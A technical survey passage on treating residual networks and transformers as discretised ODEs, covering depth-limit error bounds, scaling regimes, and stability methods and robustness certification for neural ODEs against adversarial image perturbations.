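e_{n+1} ≤ (1 + L/N) e_n + C_N/(2N²)

This is the recursion for bounded drift, with ρ = 1 + L/N and the Euler error as the disturbance at each layer. Summing it from e_0 = 0 gives

‖x_n − x(n/N)‖ ≤ (e^L − 1) C_N / (2NL)

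With L = 1 and C_N = 1, the gap is at most 0.036 for 24 layers and 0.009 for 96.

The bound on the gap vanishes with depth only if C_N grows more slowly than N, which it may not. The ODE has only a time of 1/N to change from one layer's function to the next, so if φ interpolates linearly between them, its rate of change is N times their difference. C_N stays bounded when neighbouring layers differ by about 1/N, but if they differ by 0.5 however deep the network is, C_N is about N/2, and with L = 1 the bound stays at 0.43.

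Two one-dimensional examples show that the gap itself can persist as the depth N grows. In the first, layer n outputs the number n whatever its input, so the network adds (0 + 1 + … + (N−1))/N = (N−1)/2 to the initial state. Interpolating the outputs gives the velocity Ns, which adds N/2 by time 1, so the gap is 1/2 at every depth. The relative error shrinks because both results grow with N, and the unbounded outputs might explain why the gap persists.

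In the second example, the weights are bounded: they alternate between 1 and −1. Each layer outputs the square of its weight, which is always 1, so the network adds exactly 1. If we interpolate the weights, however, they pass through zero between layers, and their square averages 1/3. The ODE therefore adds only 1/3, leaving a gap of 2/3 at every depth. Interpolating the outputs instead would give a constant velocity of 1 and no gap, so no single ODE is obviously the right one for a given network.

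We can even hold each layer's function fixed for a time of 1/N and then switch abruptly to the next, in which case both examples match their ODEs exactly. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that for transformers with bounded weights, this kind of ODE tracks the network with an error proportional to the step size. Small steps are therefore enough for some ODE to follow a given network, even if its layers do not vary smoothly with depth. But the equation is different for each N, so a theorem about a single limiting equation does not apply. For one equation to describe ever deeper networks, the layers must settle into a common pattern.

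### Whether training keeps neighbouring layers similar

Sander and colleagues prove that training can keep the weights of neighbouring layers close in linear residual networks, where f(x, θ) = θx. They assume gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, a sufficiently small initial loss, and initial weight matrices of norm at most 1/4. If neighbouring matrices initially differ by at most a constant divided by N, this remains true throughout training, though the constant may be larger. Neighbouring layers with similar weights and states receive similar gradients, so training changes their weights in similar ways.

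If the initial weights also approach a fixed function of depth at rate 1/N, the trained weights approach a Lipschitz function of depth at the same rate, and the network converges to the corresponding ODE. Starting every layer with the same weights satisfies this condition, but the usual independent random weights do not, because the difference between two random matrices doesn't shrink as the network gets deeper. The proof also does not cover nonlinear layers.

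### Crossing trajectories and backward runs

Distinct solutions of an ODE with a Lipschitz velocity never meet, so in one dimension they keep their order. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer networks on two functions of one variable. The trajectories were smooth and did not cross for x²/2, but they crossed for −x²/2, which reverses the order of positive inputs. No such ODE can reproduce that crossing. A layer can swap two states only if the slope of the term it adds is below −1 somewhere between them, so its step is far from small.

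In more dimensions, trajectories can pass around each other, and a two-dimensional plot may show crossings that do not exist in the full space. The determinant of a layer's Jacobian is a better guide. It is positive everywhere for the map of a smooth flow, so a negative determinant at even one state shows that the layer is not such a map.

Running a network backwards is a further check on its step size. To apply the adjoint method to a residual network, Sander and colleagues recover earlier states with a reversed Euler step:

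x̃_n = x̃_{n+1} − (1/N) f(x̃_{n+1}, θ_n)

This evaluates f at the later state, so the recovery is only approximate. Its error is of order 1/N if the layer functions are bounded and Lipschitz with constants that do not depend on N. Training ResNet-101 with this method failed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even though only the third stage, a run of 23 residual blocks, used the recovered states. The method succeeded in a much deeper network, which was built by pretraining a model whose blocks shared weights within each stage and then expanding it to 100 blocks per stage. The weights could differ during further training. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.1%.

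The error bound for the reversed step does not depend on the difference between neighbouring layers. The failure therefore suggests that 23 steps were too coarse, and the success is not evidence that the trained weights vary smoothly with depth.

### How scaling decides the limit

Suppose each of N layers adds an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by a scale factor. Before scaling, the sum of these numbers has a typical size of √N. A scale factor of 1/N reduces this to about 1/√N, which approaches 0 as the network gets deeper, so only what the layers have in common remains. The result can be a smooth curve that follows an ODE.

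With a factor of 1/√N, the total stays near 1 at any depth. The path approaches Brownian motion, which is continuous but too jagged to have a velocity at any moment. It obeys a stochastic differential equation, in which random increments drive the state. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rule that a factor of 1/N leads to an ODE and 1/√N with independent random weights to a stochastic equation.

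The second case matters in practice because Depth-μP, a recipe for choosing training settings that still work as networks get deeper, uses 1/√N. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) shows that a gradient step changes each layer's contribution by an amount of order 1/N. These changes depend on the other layers and do not cancel as independent noise would. In the limit, they add a drift (an ordinary velocity term) to the stochastic equation, so the trained network combines a smoother component with the noise left from its random initialization. This analysis covers linear layers and a fixed number of training steps. For a broader family of residual networks, *Sliding Networks* (2026) finds that the continuous limit generally depends on the training algorithm.

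### Theorems about continuous-depth transformers

Independent random weights cannot converge to a function of depth, because the weights of two layers remain unrelated however close the layers are. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, avoid this problem by increasing the number of attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel within a layer) along with the depth. Individual weights still change abruptly between layers, but their distribution over the heads varies continuously with depth, and the limiting ODE uses the average over that distribution.

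They prove that after any fixed number of training steps with AdamW, a standard algorithm for training language models, the typical error is at most a constant times

1/N + 1/(N^{1/3} H^{1/2})

The bound holds uniformly over inputs of bounded size, and its constant does not depend on the number of tokens. For 64 layers and 16 heads, the expression is about 0.08. Its second term dominates, and halving that term takes eight times as many layers or four times as many heads. The constant multiplying the expression depends on the length of training, among other things, so 0.08 is not an error estimate. For residual networks without attention, *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) derives sharper bounds for this kind of averaged limit and leaves the 1/√N scaling open.

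Huan and Yuan study an architecture closer to that of language models. Their error bound is proportional to the sum of the step size and the depth-averaged distance between the network's weights and a limiting weight function. They must assume that this average distance goes to zero, and they stress that bounded weights alone do not imply it.

The other two theorems give stochastic limits for networks before training. In *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026), attention contributes a smooth drift and the random MLPs contribute noise. The mean squared error is at most a constant times (log N)/N + 1/m, where m is the MLP width. Fedorov and colleagues leave out the MLP and obtain the noise from the random matrices that produce the value vectors.

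| Theorem | Causal mask | MLP | Normalisation | Factor on each update | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and Reisinger | no | no | no | 1/(NH) per head | random start, then AdamW |
| Huan and Yuan | yes | yes | yes | 1/N | any that converge across depth |
| Agazzi and colleagues | no | yes | yes | 1/N attention, 1/√N MLP | same attention in all layers, random MLPs |
| Fedorov and colleagues | no | no | yes | 1/√N | random values, fixed queries and keys |

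Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The only theorem here that includes the mask assumes that the weights follow a regular pattern across depth, but whether this is true of a trained model is what one would most like to know.

### Transformers with step size 1

Deployed transformers have limited depth and separate weights for each layer, and they usually have no explicit step size. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) treats the ordinary layer as the case h = 1 in a family with step size h. Letting h go to zero requires a choice of how the layers vary with depth, which a single trained network doesn't determine. Also, the MLP usually acts after attention, so a layer takes two successive Euler steps with different velocities. Replacing them with one joint step causes an error of order h², which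 is negligible for small h but may not be at h = 1. In Pythia-410M, attention and the MLP read the same state, so each layer is a single Euler step.

Training could make the updates small even without an explicit factor of 1/N. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns a token's hidden state. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned 99.6% of tokens by similar angles, roughly 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer, while the first and last layers turned them by close to 90 degrees. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, as it would if the layers were taking finer steps along the same path.

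Successive short steps along a smooth curve point in almost the same direction, but Liu and colleagues found only weak correlation between the updates of neighbouring layers, which is evidence against a smooth path. An ODE could still describe the average update. For example, if each update in an N-layer network has a shared part of length 1/N and an independent part of length 3/N, at right angles to the shared part and to the other independent parts, neighbouring updates are about 84 degrees apart. Over 24 layers, the shared parts add up to length 1 and the independent parts to about 0.61, so the averaged ODE describes the network poorly. Over 96 layers, the independent total falls to about 0.31, which is still large for a proof about individual inputs.

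Liu and colleagues also measured how the loss depends on depth, N, by training small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When all 128 layers had the same weights, which makes the target smooth, the part of the loss due to limited depth eventually fell as 1/N³. When the layers had independent weights, it fell as 1/N. A fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. They conclude that most layers act like an ensemble, in which each layer approximates the same overall transformation and the errors partly average out.

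The exponent is weaker evidence than the angles because an undertrained model that follows a smooth path could also have an exponent near 1. With the smooth target, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 only later, and it rose much more slowly when the target probabilities were sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

### Testing a particular model

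One can measure smoothness across depth by comparing neighbouring layers in models of several depths. If the difference multiplied by the depth N stays bounded as N grows, the evidence favours a common ODE. Comparing the layers' outputs on the same states is better than comparing their weights, because reordering the neurons inside an MLP changes the weight matrices without changing the function. Fedorov and colleagues cite numerical experiments on residual networks in which training adds a component that is strongly correlated across successive layers, whereas the correlation in Pythia is weak.

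Another test refines the step by replacing each layer with two copies that each add half as much. If the layers already approximate a flow, the output should barely change. A layer that adds −0.1u multiplies its input by 0.9, while two half-steps multiply it by 0.9025 and the exact flow by 0.905. For a layer that adds −1.5u, the three factors are −0.5, 0.0625 and 0.22, so the output changes a lot, which shows that the original step was too coarse. Sander and colleagues did a similar test by transferring shared weights to deeper networks, which take smaller steps because of the 1/N factor. Accuracy stayed above 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and above 72% on ImageNet. This supports the ODE reading for networks with shared weights, where no interpolation between different layers' weights is needed.

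When each layer has its own weights, one can insert an intermediate layer between each pair of neighbours and halve every step size. The intermediate layer can average either the neighbours' weights or their outputs. In the example with alternating weights, averaging the weights gives a layer that outputs 0, while averaging the outputs gives one that outputs 1 and leaves the result unchanged. A failure under one rule is therefore evidence only against the ODE which that rule defines. Because all these tests use sampled inputs, passing them does not establish an error bound for every input.

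### Which stability tools need the ODE

Discrete-time stability theory applies directly to the layers. The product of Lipschitz constants, the margin certificate and the bounded-drift recursion hold for any finite sequence of layers, even with step size 1 and unrelated weights. Lyapunov functions and invariant sets also work if checked from layer to layer. The one-sided Lipschitz condition remains useful too, provided the step-size limit 2c/L² is at least 1.

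If a network does not follow an ODE, conclusions that depend on continuous motion may not hold. These include the growth bound e^{bt}, the invariance of a set when proved only from velocities on its boundary, and the result that distinct inputs never merge.

A network that only approximately follows an ODE can still be certified through it if the gap between their outputs is proved to be at most g for all relevant inputs. The distance between two network outputs then exceeds the distance between the corresponding ODE outputs by at most 2g. If the flow is non-expansive and its final state is the vector of class scores, certifying a radius of 0.141 for the flow itself requires a margin of 0.2. For a 24-layer network with L = 1 and C_N = 1, g is 0.036 and the required margin rises to 0.30. If neighbouring layers differ so much that C_N = N/2, g is 0.43 and the required margin is 1.4.

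## Neural ODEs trained to be stable

Early experiments suggested that neural ODEs withstand adversarial attacks (small input changes chosen to cause errors) better than ordinary residual networks. De Marinis and colleagues recount one explanation, which, as the previous section explained, works only when the state is a single number: solution curves never cross, so a curve that starts between two others stays between them. Ordinary training also puts no useful limit on how far apart the solutions from two neighbouring inputs can drift, so several groups have tried to impose stability through the form of the equation, the training loss or the weights.

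### Skew-symmetric dynamics

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built a network from blocks with two coupled states:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

Here σ is an increasing activation function and γ a small damping constant. Without σ and γ, the block only rotates the combined state, so it preserves all distances. For γ > 0 and strictly increasing σ, the paper states a theorem that for every δ > 0 there is a positive distance such that inputs within that distance of each other give outputs that differ by at most δ, however long the flow runs.

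Their proof shows that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part, which is not enough in general when the Jacobian changes along the trajectory. A Lyapunov function gives a safer argument. Stack x and z into one vector u, so that du/dt = σ(Bu) for a single matrix B, and let w = Bu. Let V be the sum over all neurons of the integral of σ from 0 to w_i. The antisymmetric part of B cancels, which leaves

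dV/dt = σ(w)ᵀ B σ(w) = −γ ‖σ(w)‖²

If σ(0) = 0, V falls until the state reaches the only equilibrium, so nearby trajectories eventually converge. But neither argument establishes how small the input distance must be, so neither gives a certified radius. Two trajectories can also separate before they converge. The matrix [[−1, 4], [−4, −1]] from an earlier section is a damped rotation of this kind, and its logarithmic norm rose to 1.3 when one neuron's slope fell to 0.1. The experiments also used γ = 0 by default, in which case V stays constant and the theorem does not apply.

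### A stable equilibrium for each class

Kang and colleagues (2021) proposed an ODE with one Lyapunov-stable equilibrium per class, so that a slightly disturbed input flows to the same equilibrium as the original. The equation du/dt = u − u³ from an earlier section is a two-class version. According to De Marinis and colleagues, the method also separates the equilibria of different classes by minimising the largest cosine similarity between them.

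If an equilibrium is stable, trajectories that start in some neighbourhood of it converge to it. Terms in the training loss encourage the network to have such equilibria, but they do not prove that a given test image starts in the right neighbourhood, or establish how far it is from the edge. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025) argue more generally, in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, against relying on convergence, because trajectories that eventually converge can first move arbitrarily far apart, and a classifier reads the state at a finite time, when they may still be far apart.

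De Marinis and colleagues tested only the part of Kang's design that separates the classes in the final layer, so their results provide little evidence about the equilibria themselves. Separating the classes barely helped against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. With a change of 0.06 per pixel, accuracy on MNIST was 52%, compared with 50% for an ordinary neural ODE.

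### Lyapunov training losses

LyaNet (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) starts from a function V that measures how wrong the current state is, and trains the ODE to make V decrease. Its loss is the average over sampled states of

max(0, dV/dt + κV)

A state adds nothing to the loss if V decreases there at a relative rate of at least κ. If this condition held at every state, V would provably shrink at least as fast as e^{−κt}. With κ = 2, for example, it would fall from 1 to at most about 0.135 by time 1. Training encourages the condition but doesn't guarantee it everywhere, because even zero loss on the sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked.

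Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested a neural network controller trained with LyaNet to keep a simulated segway upright. From 1,000 difficult starting states in a safe set, 90.2% of the trajectories stayed in the set, but only 52.6% did when an adversary could alter each physical parameter by up to 2%. They could not certify the controller even for unaltered parameters.

### Contraction penalties

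Zakwan and colleagues penalise violations of contraction. Computing the Jacobian at every state is expensive, so for the equation dx/dt = σ(Wx + b) they derive a condition on the weights alone. If the slopes of σ lie between 0.1 and 1, the flow contracts whenever every neuron i satisfies

−0.2 W_ii > ρ + Σ_{j≠i} (|W_ij| + |W_ji|)

Each neuron's self-damping, set by W_ii, must outweigh its coupling to the others. With ρ = 2, the value used in the experiments, W_ii must be below −10 even without coupling, and below −20 if the coupling terms add up to 2. For convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, the bounds on these sums come directly from the filter entries.

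The stated contraction rate is ρ, but the proof bounds the Jacobian plus its transpose, which is twice the symmetric part, so the guaranteed rate is ρ/2. Over the flow time of 0.1, ρ = 2 guarantees only that gaps between trajectories shrink to about 90% of their initial size. Even this guarantee is conditional, because the penalty is one term in the training loss and the optimiser may leave it above zero. The layers before and after the ODE have no bound.

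On MNIST, the penalty left clean accuracy at 98% and raised accuracy from 45% to 79% under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats small FGSM-like steps within a limit on the total change, accuracy rose from 36% to 66% with a limit of 0.03 per pixel. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it rose from 11% to 26% at the same limit. These are averages over ten training runs. Accuracy hardly changed as ρ varied from 0.1 to 15, although the guaranteed shrinkage over the flow ranges from 0.5% to 53%. The gain may therefore come more from a general effect of the penalty on the weights than from the contraction rate it targets.

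### Small weight changes that lower the logarithmic norm

De Marinis and colleagues first train a neural ODE in the usual way, then look for the smallest change to its weight matrix that brings the worst-case logarithmic norm down to a target δ. An inner loop searches for the best direction for a change of fixed size, and an outer loop adjusts the size until the logarithmic norm reaches δ. They then freeze the new matrix and retrain the other layers. With a flow time of 1 and a final layer of norm 1, the Lipschitz constant of the whole MNIST network is at most e^δ ‖A₁‖, where A₁ is the first layer's matrix.

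This bound is guaranteed to hold only if the computed norm is the largest over all slopes that the activation function allows. The maximum occurs where every slope takes one of its two extreme values, which leaves 2^64 combinations for the 64 neurons. The algorithm searches these locally, and if it misses the largest value, the bound is too small. In a three-neuron illustration, two combinations were local maxima at the same time, and the algorithm detected only one.

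On MNIST, accuracy under FGSM at strength 0.06 rose from 50% to 84%, while clean accuracy stayed near 98%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM at strength 0.006 rose from 32% to 47%. Results were similar on FashionMNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The evaluation favours the method because both attacks take only a single gradient step, and because δ was selected separately for each attack strength, which a defender would not know in advance. The experiments report accuracy under attack rather than certified radii, which the Lipschitz bound could in principle supply.

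### How adaptive solvers hid the gradients

The skew-symmetric network at first looked like a breakthrough. Huang, Yu and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and compared it with a 10-layer residual network trained by TRADES, a leading method that uses adversarial examples. They also tried replacing only the residual network's first layer with a skew-symmetric block. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with each pixel changed by up to 0.031.

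| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-symmetric first layer | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| Skew-symmetric throughout | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| Residual network with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Against PGD with 20 steps, both stabilised networks beat TRADES by more than 16 points, and their clean accuracy was also much higher. Both fell more than 28 points behind TRADES under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients of a different loss based on the gap between class scores. The same happened under SPSA, which uses no gradients and instead estimates an attack direction from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. SPSA has less information than PGD and is weaker against the TRADES network, but it was far stronger against the stabilised networks, which suggests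 that their gradients gave PGD poor attack directions.

The source appeared to be the numerical solver. At each step, an adaptive solver such as DOPRI5 computes two approximations of different accuracy and uses their difference to estimate the error and choose the step size, so the steps depend on the input. In one run with a tolerance of 0.1, the first step ended at time 0.262 after one PGD iteration and at 0.244 after 1,000. Huang, Yu and colleagues argue that these shifts disturb the gradients that PGD follows.

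When they trained a larger network with fixed-size Euler steps, its accuracy was 94.41% on clean data and 0% under PGD. With DOPRI5, it was 94.22% and 71.20%. An ordinary neural ODE without skew symmetry had an accuracy under PGD of 0% with Euler and 42.69% with DOPRI5. Skew symmetry was therefore not sufficient for the apparent robustness, and some of that robustness appeared without it. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the solver, because a separate network was trained with each one, and the paper's title includes the word "might". The CW and SPSA results do not have this problem, because those attacks were run on the same networks that had resisted PGD.

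Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and here it was too high by at least 50 points. Empirical robustness claims for neural ODEs are therefore hard to interpret without a gradient-free attack, an attack with a different loss, and a test with fixed solver steps. For example, De Marinis and colleagues cite work by Carrara and others in which robustness improved when the solver's tolerance was larger at test time than in training. The attacker typically uses the training tolerance, so the improvement could be due to the attack being computed for a different solver setting.

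Zakwan and colleagues used fixed Euler steps. They also tested the penalised network on PGD examples generated on an ordinary neural ODE, and it classified 89.3% correctly at 0.03. Attacking the penalised network directly reduced this to 64.9%. If its gradients had been useless to an attacker, the direct attack would probably have been the weaker one, so the result is reassuring, but CW and SPSA attacks would have been more informative.

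### FI-ODE: certifying a set of correct states

*FI-ODE* proves robustness instead of testing it with attacks. The model's state is a list of ten class probabilities, which all start at 0.1 for every image. The image affects only the velocity. An earlier section described the forward-invariant set in which the correct class leads, and the Lyapunov function V, which is 1 minus that lead. All ten classes are tied at the start, so V = 1 and the state lies on the boundary of this set. If the velocity points inward everywhere on the boundary, the state enters the set and never leaves.

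The state must remain a valid list of probabilities, so a small optimisation step replaces the network's proposed velocity with the nearest one that keeps the entries summing to 1 and prevents any from becoming negative. This also makes the boundary bounded, so a finite grid can cover it.

Layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, enforce the Lipschitz restriction. A change of length ε in the image then changes the velocity by at most ε, and V has Lipschitz constant √2. Certifying a radius of 0.141 therefore requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.141 × √2 = 0.2 at every boundary state for the original image. Training uses LyaNet's loss but gradually shifts sampling from the whole state space to the region where the correct class leads.

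Certification begins with a grid of boundary states whose entries are multiples of 1/40. For ten classes, the grid has about 41 million points. Every boundary state differs from some grid point by at most 1/40 in each entry, so the straight-line distance between them is at most √10/40 ≈ 0.079. If the velocity is also 1-Lipschitz in the state, as the paper states, the rate of change of V can differ by up to 0.11 over this distance. V must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.31 at a grid point to certify the states around it. With a spacing of 1/20, the required rate rises to 0.42.

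Certified accuracy therefore depends heavily on the density of the grid. With Lipschitz bounds between grid points, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% at a spacing of 1/20, 27.40% at 1/30 and 33.46% at 1/40. CROWN, a program that encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions over a small region, gave tighter bounds and raised the accuracy at 1/40 to 42.27%, but increased the computation time from 2.8 to 240 seconds.

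On MNIST, the network classified 99.35% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 95.75% at radius 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. The following table gives the CIFAR-10 results at radius 0.141, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Lyapunov loss | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| LyaNet with Lipschitz restriction | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| LyaNet with new sampling, no Lipschitz restriction | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
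| Full method | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The network without the Lipschitz restriction had the best accuracy under attack but no certificates. It may be robust, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. The Lyapunov loss also matters a great deal, whereas the new sampling adds less than one point on images. On the segway, however, only boundary-focused sampling combined with adversarial training produced a controller with a proof covering all parameter changes of up to 2%. That proof took 55 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for unaltered parameters.

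About 25% of CIFAR-10 images withstood the attack but received no certificate. Some may be vulnerable to a better attack. Others may go uncertified only because the method is stricter than necessary, since it checks the whole boundary even though every trajectory starts from the same point. The number of grid points also grows so quickly with the number of classes that the method is infeasible for a 1,000-class problem. The theorem concerns the exact flow, so a solver that takes large steps could still leave the set, as the Euler step did in the cubic example. The next section compares these results with those of discrete Lipschitz networks at the same radius.

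### GAINS: certifying the solver as well

In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) certify the computation that the solver actually performs. This is difficult because an adaptive solver can choose any step size in a continuous range, so even a small set of inputs can produce infinitely many sequences of steps.

The GAINS system restricts how the solver chooses its step size. After each step, the solver may multiply the step size by a fixed factor such as 2, keep it, or reject the step and halve the step size. It always picks a step at least half as long as a fully adaptive solver would, so it needs at most about twice as many steps. A set of inputs produces finitely many sequences of step sizes, but their number still grows exponentially with the duration of the flow.

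Many of these sequences pass through the same time with the same step size, and GAINS merges them. Suppose the flow runs from 0 to 1 and the first step size is 1/2. GAINS computes lower and upper bounds on the error estimate over all inputs in the set. If the bounds allow the step to be either accepted or rejected, GAINS follows both branches. One moves to time 1/2 with step size 1/2, and the other stays at time 0 with step size 1/4. From time 0, the solver may reach time 1/4 and either keep the step size or double it. Whenever two branches arrive at the same time and step size, GAINS keeps one set of bounds that contains both. The number of steps to analyse then grows roughly with the square of the duration.

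To tighten the result, GAINS also bounds the final state with linear functions of the input. Different branches give different upper bounds u₁ and u₂ for the same quantity, and a valid bound must be at least as large as both. Since max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁), GAINS can merge the two with the standard linear bounds for a ReLU neuron.

On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, ordinary training gave 98.8% clean accuracy, and adversarial training gave 99.2% clean accuracy and 95.4% under attack. Neither produced any certificates. Training on the GAINS bounds reduced clean accuracy to 95.5% but gave 89.0% certified accuracy. A network trained for larger changes had 91.8% clean accuracy and 79.7% certified accuracy at 0.2. Clean accuracy fell more on FashionMNIST, from 88.6% to 75.1%, and certified accuracy at 0.1 was 62.5%.

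*FI-ODE* limits the Euclidean length of a disturbance, whereas GAINS limits the change to each pixel separately. A disturbance of length 0.1 changes each pixel by at most 0.1, so if both use the same pixel scale, a GAINS certificate at 0.1 covers every disturbance that an *FI-ODE* certificate at 0.1 covers. It also covers a change of 0.1 in all 784 pixels at once, which has length 2.8.

Zeqiri and colleagues also used GAINS to forecast medical time series from the PHYSIO-NET dataset. They count a forecast as robust if its worst-case error is at most 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01. For forecasts 24 hours ahead and disturbances of 0.1, certified training raised the share of provably robust forecasts from 0% to 89.4%, but also raised the average error from 0.512 to 0.537.

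A proof should cover the solver as well as the differential equation, because perturbing the input can change the solver's step sizes. A proof about the equation alone would not cover the numerical effects of these changes. In one experiment, an attack that aimed only to change the sequence of step sizes succeeded on 98.9% of MNIST images for the ordinary network at a perturbation size of 0.1, and on 65% to 73% for networks trained with GAINS.

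### How hard verification can become

GAINS runs in polynomial time because its bounds may be loose, so it can fail to certify a safe input. An exact verifier would always give the right answer, but *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows how hard exact verification can be. The paper studies reachability, the problem of deciding whether a repeated update takes any state in a starting region to a target region within T steps. This is the certification problem if the starting region contains all allowed disturbances of an image and the target contains the misclassified states.

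For discretised piecewise-affine neural ODEs in dimension 5, the difficulty of the problem depends on how the time limit T is written. If T is written in unary, as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. If T is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete, and provably no polynomial-time algorithm exists. A limit of one million steps takes only 20 binary digits, so simulating the system can take exponentially longer than reading the input. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly.

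The proof constructs a ReLU network with four neurons per layer that can simulate any computer program when applied repeatedly. The base-4 digits of a coordinate store the program's memory, with only 1 and 3 valid. One coordinate rises above zero as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, so states that do not encode a real computation cannot count as solutions. Deciding whether the network ever reaches the target then amounts to deciding whether the program halts. A known correspondence between such networks and discretised ODEs extends the result to dimension 5. Estimating the network's worst-case output to within any error below 1/4 is equally hard.

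These are worst-case results, so a polynomial-time verifier may still certify most inputs of a network trained for verification, as GAINS does on MNIST. The construction also depends on strong expansion. Reading the next digit multiplies a coordinate by 4, so in double-precision arithmetic, which has 53 binary digits, rounding errors would overwrite the stored memory after about 27 such steps.

Bournez and colleagues believe that non-expansive networks avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases, but they leave this open. If the update is strictly contracting, checking a fixed number of steps can settle whether the network ever reaches a target. For example, suppose each step shrinks distances to 90% of their previous value in a region of diameter 2, and the fixed point lies more than 0.01 from the target. After 51 steps every state is within 0.01 of the fixed point, so no later step can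 reach the target. The problem is therefore decidable by checking the first 51 steps, though this may still be hard.

The theorem also does not settle what the exact flow can do. It is an open problem in any dimension whether the continuous solution of a piecewise-affine ODE with a finite Lipschitz constant can simulate an arbitrary program.

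## Residual layers with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Certifying a neural ODE with *FI-ODE* or GAINS takes a lot of computation after training. A network of discrete layers avoids this if each layer's formula guarantees that the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, and computing the margin certificate takes only one forward pass.

### Why ordinary residual layers do not qualify

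In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) note that the earlier bound of 1 + Lip(f) for a residual layer x + f(x) is hard to improve without further assumptions about f. Even if Lip(f) is only 0.05 in every layer, the bound for 120 layers is about 350, so certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of 70 instead of 0.2.

Like Grönwall's bound, this one ignores the direction of the correction, so the solution is to build layers whose corrections always point in a direction that helps bound their Lipschitz constants.

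### The convex potential layer

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, proposed the layer

x_new = x − (2/‖A‖²) Aᵀσ(Ax + b)

Here A is a trainable matrix with largest singular value ‖A‖, b is a trainable vector, and σ is ReLU or another activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1. The matrix A appears twice, and this makes the correction a step downhill on a convex function. Let φ be a function with derivative σ. For ReLU, φ(s) is s²/2 for positive s and 0 otherwise. Since σ never decreases, φ is convex, and so is the sum over the rows a_i of A,

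F(x) = Σ_i φ(a_i · x + b_i)

The gradient of F, Aᵀσ(Ax + b), is ‖A‖²-Lipschitz. An earlier section showed that a gradient step on such a function is non-expansive for step sizes up to 2/‖A‖², which is the step size this layer uses.

The proof is also short without that result. Take two inputs with difference u = x − y, and let v = σ(Ax + b) − σ(Ay + b) be the difference between their activations. Because the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, v_i has the same sign as (Au)_i and is no larger in size. Therefore

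v_i² ≤ v_i (Au)_i

Adding this up over all neurons gives ‖v‖² ≤ ⟨v, Au⟩. After a step of size η, the squared gap between the two states is

‖u − ηAᵀv‖² = ‖u‖² − 2η⟨v, Au⟩ + η²‖Aᵀv‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − η(2 − η‖A‖²) ‖v‖²

For any η between 0 and 2/‖A‖², the last term only reduces the gap.

With one neuron and ReLU, the layer folds space along the hyperplane a · x + b = 0. It reflects every point on the positive side across the hyperplane and leaves points on the other side unchanged. The distance between two points stays the same if they are on the same side and never increases if they are on opposite sides. In one dimension with b = 0, the fold is the function −|x|.

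The guarantee depends on computing ‖A‖ accurately. Meunier and colleagues estimate it with power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by A and Aᵀ and rescales it. One iteration per training step is enough because the weights change slowly, and Meunier and colleagues run 100 iterations per layer before certifying. The estimate can still be too small, as an earlier section noted. If it were 1% too small in every layer, each layer could stretch some distances by about 4%, and 120 layers could stretch them by a factor of up to about 119. Brau and colleagues recommend methods such as Gram iteration, which gives an upper bound on the norm.

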